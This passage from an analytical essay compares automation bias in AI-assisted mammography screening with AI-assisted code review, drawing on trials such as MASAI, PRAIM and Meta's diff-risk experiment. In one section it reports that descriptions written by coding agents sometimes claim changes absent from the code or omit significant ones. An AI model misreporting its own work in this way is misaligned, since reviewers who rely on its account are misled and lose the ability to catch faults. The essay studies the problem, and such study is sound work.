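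*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology trainees, also found that experience protected readers from misleading AI output. Such output nearly halved early trainees' accuracy on cancers, but trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation did as well as before.

But even long experience may not protect readers from the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

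The readers also improved on the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It is odd that false marks would lead to fewer false alarms. Perhaps the readers called back fewer women the second time, whether or not the women had cancer, which would explain both results even if the absence of AI marks had no special effect. Or low AI scores may have reassured readers who were worried about a spot, since the system displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with marks scored between 10 and 35. Six of the 10 readers flagged it without AI, and two flagged it with AI. The experiment would have distinguished these explanations better if half the readers had started with the AI.

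Eye-tracking showed that readers paused on the missed cancers slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47). This change is small beside the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so most of the drop probably came from how readers judged what they saw rather than where they looked.

A narrower search isn't always harmful. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on flagged areas, spent less on the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. If the marks are good enough, the time they save on empty tissue outweighs the occasional cancer they lead readers to miss.

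### Keeping the marks back

If readers search less once they see marks, showing the marks later should help. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched the image before seeing any marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well because few chose to.

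Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a strong warning with explicit instructions reduced over-reliance on CAD, while only telling people about its drawbacks had no effect. Readers in Alberdi's experiment were told to examine the films before the marks, yet they did worse than readers without marks. Software that withholds the marks until the reader has finished seems more effective than an instruction.

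### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need two readers. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and each score was meant to cover about a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots, but only on mammograms scored 8 or higher, to avoid distracting readers with false marks. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks only after they had read the images.

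The trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same radiologists read for both groups. The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts of cancers diagnosed between screenings.

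| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance. At 50 mammograms an hour, the method saved nearly 1,000 hours of reading.

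The trial tested single reading, scores and marks together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Having only one reader should by itself reduce the number of cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group this size. The scores and marks together must have more than made up for that loss.

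The designers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to look harder at a mammogram they knew was high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms on one they knew was low-risk. The same tendency to be guided by the computer made readers miss unmarked cancers in the experiments. The radiologists still didn't always follow the scores. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that they called back only 38.9% of these women.

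Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to trust the AI too much over time. The increase in cancers found was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI, and perhaps trusting it more. More trust helps as long as the AI performs well, but it could do harm if an update makes the AI worse. The trial used one version of one AI system, at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists.

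### Cancers that screening missed

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, because some cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 without it (1.76 per 1,000). Before the trial, the team had decided to accept the method if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than usual. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed. The difference could easily be due to chance, although Lund University reported fewer missed cancers in its headline.

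Gommers and colleagues also report higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers found at screening or between screenings that were found at screening, which is 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. Finding harmless cancers raises this ratio without helping anyone. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 65 could be cancers that would have surfaced at the next screening or later, which is a real gain, or cancers that would never have surfaced. Some may reflect chance differences between the groups.

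Most of the evidence favours earlier detection. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and many of these were small. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread and might never do so, but none were of the lowest grade. By contrast, according to Lång and colleagues, Fenton's team found 34% more in situ cancers after clinics adopted conventional CAD, with no matching increase in invasive ones. The women's next screenings should show how many of MASAI's extra cancers were worth finding.

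### How well the score sorted mammograms

Lång and colleagues broke down the first 40,000 women in the AI group by score.

| AI score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1, with marks | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2, with marks | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of mammograms with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Meta's best risk model, by comparison, caught 42% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes. If the radiologists had skipped the mammograms scored 1 to 7, they would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers.

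These figures have the same labelling problem as code triage, because they count only the cancers that somebody found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, also included interval cancers. The version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. A test using only cancers that radiologists had found would make the newer version look clearly better at triage, although it was no better at spotting the cancers that people miss.

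Some of these misses are unavoidable. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Others grow between screenings or don't show up on a mammogram.

Other trials have divided the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises one in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The AI and the remaining radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. The review advises against combining that trial's results with MASAI's, because the two trials were designed to answer different questions.

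### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study tested an alert that appears only when a radiologist is about to dismiss a mammogram that AI has flagged as suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" and picked out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If the radiologist judged one of these suspicious mammograms to be normal, the viewer marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

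The safety net covered 3,959 of the 260,739 mammograms that at least one radiologist read with AI. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the group. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas fewer than one early CAD mark in 100 pointed to a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. The team doesn't yet know how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

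After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment.

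PRAIM also offers a hint about how a "normal" tag affects readers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. The lower rate in the AI group would fit the tag making radiologists less careful, but it could also be due to chance or to radiologists moving doubtful cases to their usual viewer. A follow-up of interval cancers could show whether radiologists overlooked more cancers when they saw the tag.

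Eisemann and colleagues also simulated full routing, in which nobody reads the tagged mammograms. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, while calling back 15% fewer women. Both figures were calculated from mammograms that people did read, not measured in a trial of full routing.

### What carries over to code

MASAI is the best evidence that a risk score can safely reduce human reading, but every mammogram still had at least one human reader. The closest equivalent in software is a team that normally requires two reviewers and drops one for low-risk changes. RADAR and Vercel's classifier go from one human reader to none, and the closest evidence for that step is PRAIM's simulation.

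Screening programmes can also more easily afford to keep a reader on their safest cases. In MASAI's lowest band, a radiologist had to read about 5,100 mammograms to find one cancer, which takes around 100 hours. At $200 an hour, each cancer found would cost about $20,000, which many health systems would pay. By the earlier estimates for RADAR, reading the unread diffs would cost over $900,000 for each incident prevented, even if reviewers caught every fault.

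The lessons about when to show marks should apply more directly to code review. An AI reviewer's comments often appear on a change before any person opens it, like the marks that began to narrow people's search in the laboratory. A team could hide the comments until the human reviewer has submitted a first verdict, as MASAI did with its marks. It could also interrupt reviewers only when they are about to approve a change in which the AI has found something serious, as PRAIM did with its alerts. A few alerts that are often right should annoy reviewers less than a long list of comments. Experiments on code are needed to test whether marks draw reviewers' attention away from unmarked lines.

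Incident-causing code changes are also rare. Meta's data had about 2 per 1,000 changes, a lower rate than that of cancer in screening, so code reviewers get even less practice at noticing what the AI has missed. Thresholds also need maintenance in both fields. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google ran its mammography AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the incoming images differed enough from the earlier test data that the team had to recalibrate the threshold. The code a team writes changes faster than X-rays do, especially when the team adopts a new coding agent.

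Software has nothing like the follow-up that made MASAI possible. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and the MASAI team could match diagnoses in a regional cancer registry to the women in the trial, so it could count the cancers missed in each group. Missed faults in code often stay hidden, or engineers can't trace them to a change, and Vercel could count only reverts and rollbacks.

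Radiologists also look for one disease in four images, while code reviewers look for many kinds of fault, and the evidence may be in a file that the change doesn't touch. A lack of AI comments on a line should therefore reassure people less than a mammogram without marks. Triage doesn't affect the tumours being screened, but it can affect how people write code. Engineers at Ona, for example, wrote smaller changes to avoid human review.

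A software team can accept a higher miss rate than a breast screening programme, as long as a revert can undo its changes. The team can release a change to 1% of users and undo it if something breaks, whereas a woman whose cancer is missed may wait two years for her next screening.

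## Two experiments on whether code reviewers look where they are pointed

Radiologists tend to miss more cancers when software has left them unmarked. Two experiments come closest to showing whether programmers have the same weakness. In one, university researchers gave developers a ready-made review of code with planted faults and counted the faults they found, but the code came from small practice programs. In the other, Meta assigned an extra reviewer to a random half of its riskiest diffs. This trial took place in real work, but measured only how people behaved.

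### Developers who started from an AI review

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers with a median of 10 years' programming experience. They planted 48 faults in six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each with a Java and a Python version. Most of the faults, such as duplicated code or outdated documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest made the program do the wrong thing.

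Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In one condition they worked alone. In another they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third they started from a review that listed every planted fault and nothing else, which stood in for a future AI reviewer that misses nothing. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that a machine had produced it. The table compares 24 reviews from each condition.

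| | Working alone | Starting from ChatGPT's review | Starting from a perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the supplied review (mean) | none supplied | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
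| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from them finished with 50%. They therefore found only about one in seven of the faults that ChatGPT had missed, whereas people working alone found about half of all the planted faults. If the developers had also found half of the missed faults, they would have finished with 71%. The comparison is rough because it mixes means and medians, and the faults that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find.

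In the team's statistical model, developers with ChatGPT's review had the same odds of reporting a planted fault as those without it, but the sample was small, and the margin of error runs from about half the odds to double. If people working alone find 50% of faults, the true figure with ChatGPT's help could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The experiment is evidence that people didn't do their usual search in addition to ChatGPT's, but it doesn't prove that the AI review was useless.

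The longer reviews mostly contained more minor points. Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found by themselves averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. ChatGPT suggested explanatory comments for code that was already easy to follow, but missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

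Tufano and colleagues also conclude that developers kept to the places the supplied review had commented on. Reviewers in all three conditions each commented on about the same number of lines, but those who started from ChatGPT's review together commented on 23% fewer distinct lines than those working alone. Some of this overlap is automatic, since everyone who reviewed the same program in that condition received the same comments and kept most of them. Comments also don't show which lines someone read. Better evidence of a narrower search is that developers failed to add planted faults missing from the supplied review. If two colleagues start from the same AI review, the second probably contributes less than a second independent reader would.

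Developers took longer with the supplied reviews than without them, though the difference could be due to chance. They had to read and check even the perfect review, and spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments with it, compared with 12 when working alone. Their confidence barely differed between conditions, although one group reported all the planted faults and the others reported half. So a team can't judge how much reviewers missed by how confident they are.

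GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would presumably find more of these faults. That could help a great deal, since developers given the perfect review accepted its comments and reported nearly everything it contained. But no real reviewer is perfect, and narrowing the search does the most harm when people and machines notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 reviewed 240 pull requests on which people had already commented. It suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers did, but spotted only 10% of the issues they had raised.

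### An extra reviewer for Meta's riskiest diffs

Meta's trial directed reviewers to whole diffs instead of lines. For five weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues took the riskiest 5% of diffs, according to the Diff Risk Score, and randomly split them into two groups. The 7,981 diffs in the control group went through ordinary review. For the other 7,813, the system assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code or the author's work. If the author tried to land the diff while it still had a high score and lacked that reviewer's approval, a warning appeared, which the author could bypass by giving a reason.

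The table shows relative differences between the groups, so if authors normally abandoned 10 of every 100 such diffs, they would have abandoned about 11.3 with the new system.

| Measure | Difference with the extra reviewer and warning |
|---|---|
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
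| All comments | +6.18% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of each diff | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the diff | +0.97% |
| Time from publishing the diff to closing it | +0.45% |

The paper's abstract describes the 0.45% as reviewing time, but the detailed results give 0.97% for reviewing time. All these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers formally rejected diffs about equally often in both groups, so the extra abandoned diffs came from authors changing their minds, perhaps after reading the comments.

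This is good evidence that a risk score can change what people do, because the diffs that got the extra reviewer were chosen at random. It is weaker evidence that anyone read more carefully. If two people normally look at a diff, a third who spent as long as they each did would raise the total time by 50%, but the measured time rose by less than 1%. Perhaps the extra reviewer often skimmed the diff, replaced someone who would have reviewed it anyway, or was already reviewing it. The measure may also be an average per reviewer, in which case the extra person read for about as long as everyone else.

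Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that comments and viewing time are only proxies for quality and that they didn't measure incidents. The trial was large enough to have revealed a big effect on incidents. In Meta's 2023 test data, about 80 of the 9,000 diffs in the riskiest 5% caused incidents. At that rate, the diffs in the trial would have caused about 140 incidents, or 70 in each group, and Meta would have had a good chance of detecting a fall of 40% or more. Detecting a smaller fall would have required a longer trial.

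The lower scores are hard to interpret because authors could avoid needing the extra reviewer's approval by getting their diffs below the threshold. Some authors probably removed a dangerous edit or put it behind a switch, which makes a diff safer. Others could have reworded the test plan, which is also an input to the model, or moved half the edit into another diff. Either change would lower the score without removing a fault. Abandoned diffs are hard to interpret for the same reason, since an author can resubmit the same code in smaller pieces. Counting incidents from everything the author landed afterwards would distinguish these cases.

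The trial also didn't measure how reviewers treated unmarked lines. Meta's review tool highlights the snippets it rates as risky, but Paraspatki and colleagues describe the difference between the groups as the extra reviewer and the warning. They didn't record where in a diff people looked or which faults they missed, so the extra comments may have clustered on the highlighted snippets while reviewers neglected the rest. Vercel's figures are also incomplete. Its reviewers raised more security concerns about high-risk changes, but nobody reported how many were justified.

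Engineers complained that the extra reviewer often lacked the right knowledge. Meta therefore ran a two-week trial on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%, comparing the old method of choosing reviewers with one that favoured people who had recently commented on the same files or worked with the author. The chosen reviewers commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more diffs, and total viewing time rose by 10.79%. Choosing a better-informed person seems to have increased reading far more than adding a person did. But accepting more diffs does not show that reviewers found more faults, and neither the final risk scores nor the number of abandoned diffs changed detectably.

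### One comment as a reminder

A single comment seems to have a different effect from a whole review. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review one of two short Java changes. Each change contained two bugs of one type and one bug of another. About half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other matching bug and distract them from the bug of the other type.

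| | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Change 1: second bug of the type in the comment (missing check for empty values) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Change 1: different bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Change 2: second bug of the type in the comment (mishandled boundary case) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Change 2: different bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment helped greatly when it concerned a type of bug that developers seldom look for. Few check whether a function handles an empty value, because they expect the calling code to check. The comment made little difference for boundary cases, which reviewers already look for. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are useful reminders and don't distract people from other bugs.

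The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. In both changes, developers who saw the comment found the different bug less often. Overall, 27 of 43 found it, compared with 30 of 42 who saw no comment. The difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a drop of 25 percentage points. Spadini and colleagues expect a larger experiment to find at most a trivial effect, though the 15-point gap in the first change wouldn't be trivial if it were real.

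The two university experiments may both be right. One comment about one bug doesn't suggest that anyone has searched the rest of the change, whereas a review with nine comments looks complete. If that explains the results, the danger is that a review appears to have covered everything, and a tool could reduce it by stating clearly what it hasn't covered. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of comments.

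### File order and labels

Review tools direct attention even without AI, because most list a change's files alphabetically and people tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files near the top received more comments. They then asked 106 developers to review a five-file change with one bug planted in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two files for some of the developers.

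One of the bugs was a "greater than" that should have been "greater than or equal to", the same mistake as in the online shop's delivery rule. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last. If half would have found it in the first file, only about a quarter would have found it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug, a missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong case. Perhaps experienced programmers recognise a missing instruction like this even when tired, but have to compare the code with its description to check a boundary.

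The effect is harder to see in project histories. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and found that later bug fixes touched 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of the files listed thirtieth. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. More than half of all files needed a later fix wherever they appeared, which suggests that many of those fixes were unrelated to the original review.

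In their data, each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file would get a comment by about 8.7%, so those odds roughly halve between a change with two files and one with ten. Files with more comments weren't less likely to need fixing later. Reviewers probably comment most on the code that is hardest to get right, so this doesn't mean that comments are useless, but it is a reason not to count the extra comments in Meta's trial as prevented defects. Comments are an even poorer guide to human attention in public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests there received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest.

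Labels also draw reviewers' attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of an invented AI tool, rotating the labels so that some participants saw a segment labelled and others saw it unlabelled. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex segments. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length across labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labelled code no more thoroughly.

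The researchers didn't score how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Each review also had a 10-minute limit, so extra time on labelled code may have left less for the rest of the file. Of the 32 participants, 20 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. People may not notice how a label changes the way they read, so asking reviewers whether AI marks influence them is a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

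### Summaries that reviewers read before the code

An AI-written summary influences a reviewer more broadly than a mark does, because it sets expectations about the whole change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. A formula flagged 406 of them (1.7%) as badly mismatched with the code, based on the length of the description relative to the size of the edit and whether it mentioned the right files and type of task. When people checked 600 cases by hand, about three-quarters of the formula's flags were correct, but it had found only 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates held across all the pull requests, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4%. Neither figure includes descriptions that mention the right files but get the logic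 wrong.

The team also sorted 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly wrong. About 45% claimed changes that weren't in the code, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholder text. Omissions probably make faults hardest to catch, because nothing prompts a reviewer to look for an edit that the description leaves out, whereas a reviewer who can't find a promised edit learns that something is wrong. Among refactors, omission was the most common problem, at 40.5%. This is a concern for triage systems such as Vercel's, whose classifier reads the description along with the code and treats refactors as low-risk.

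Maintainers merged 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. This could mean that reviewers notice misleading descriptions, or that many of the mismatched pull requests were unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the edit isn't empty and to look for markers of work in progress. Maintainers merged 115 of the mismatched pull requests, and the study doesn't show whether those contained more faults.

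*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits better than people did, but people summarised whole pull requests better. The study scored how similar the texts were, not whether they were true.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers read a summary in place of the code, but the survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that some could. In it, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers also reported using AI to understand changes and worried about relying on it too much. A reviewer who mainly judges intent can get much of what they need from a good description, and may then read the code only to confirm it.

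An accurate summary can still mislead reviewers by leaving something out. Suppose an AI summary of the online shop's change correctly said that orders of exactly $50 now qualify for free delivery and that the change includes a test. A reviewer would have no reason to think of the payment code that uses the same comparison. A team could measure this effect by planting a fault in a part of the change that the summary omits, then comparing how many reviewers find it with and without the summary.

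### Choosing when to show marks, and how many

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has finished. None of their groups worked this way, so they base this advice on what happened when the AI review came first. By the earlier estimate, reviewers who found half the faults by themselves and then saw ChatGPT's list could finish with up to 71%, or less if they and ChatGPT tend to miss the same faults. The direct evidence for delaying marks comes from medical images, where people who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers. *First Impressions* (2026) found similarly that an AI summary of product reviews swayed readers more if they saw it before the customers' reviews, while the reviews themselves had the same influence in either order. A code summary might therefore also do less harm if reviewers see it after their first reading.

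Tufano and colleagues accept that delaying the AI's comments won't save time, since the reviewer reads the whole change first and then checks the comments too. A reviewer in a hurry could also submit an empty first verdict just to see them. Spadini and colleagues considered hiding earlier reviewers' comments but decided against it, because colleagues would report the same bugs twice and learn less from each other. That objection is weaker for AI comments, since delaying them doesn't interrupt a conversation between colleagues. The reminder effect should also still work after a delay, because a reviewer who sees a comment about empty values can go back and look for more.

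Another option is to give the AI's comments to the author before a colleague sees the change, as Newman and colleagues recommend. The author fixes the marked faults before the review, so the reviewer has no list of them to rely on. But the reviewer may assume that the code is already clean. Some of the developers the researchers interviewed trusted AI to deal with defects and so felt comfortable reviewing only at a high level. Nobody is then looking for a small but serious bug that the AI missed.

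Telling reviewers what the AI didn't check has the least evidence to support it. Rahman, Codabux and Roy propose an indicator that shows how much of each file reviewers have covered, but they haven't tested it. A tool could easily record which files the AI opened and whether it ran the tests, but listing the kinds of fault it never considered would be much harder. Spadini's results suggest that a specific note would work better than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In that study, a comment about one neglected type of bug raised the share of reviewers who found another bug of that type from 2 in 17 to 13 in 21. In the shop's case, "did not search for other uses of this comparison" would have directed the reviewer to the payment code. But if the same note appeared on every change, people would soon stop reading it.

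The case for limiting the number of marks is stronger, but it concerns reviewers' time, not detection. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that wrote code to resolve reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the suggested code, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each diff because they felt responsible for checking it. When Meta showed the suggestions to authors and collapsed them for reviewers, who could still open them, the slowdown was no longer detectable. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company that used automated review comments. Developers acted on many of the comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close. Kamalı and colleagues cite research that classed 44% of human review comments as not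 useful.

Showing fewer marks leaves more faults unmarked, so a limit helps detection only if people search the rest of the change. Tufano's experiment is weak evidence that they might. Developers added 5.6 issues to the perfect review, which had four comments on average, and 4.7 to ChatGPT's, which had nearly nine. Developers given no review reported 7.7, but some of those were faults that the supplied reviews already covered, so reduced searching doesn't explain the whole difference. A team that wants to limit marks could show reviewers only the findings serious enough to block a change and send the rest to the author.
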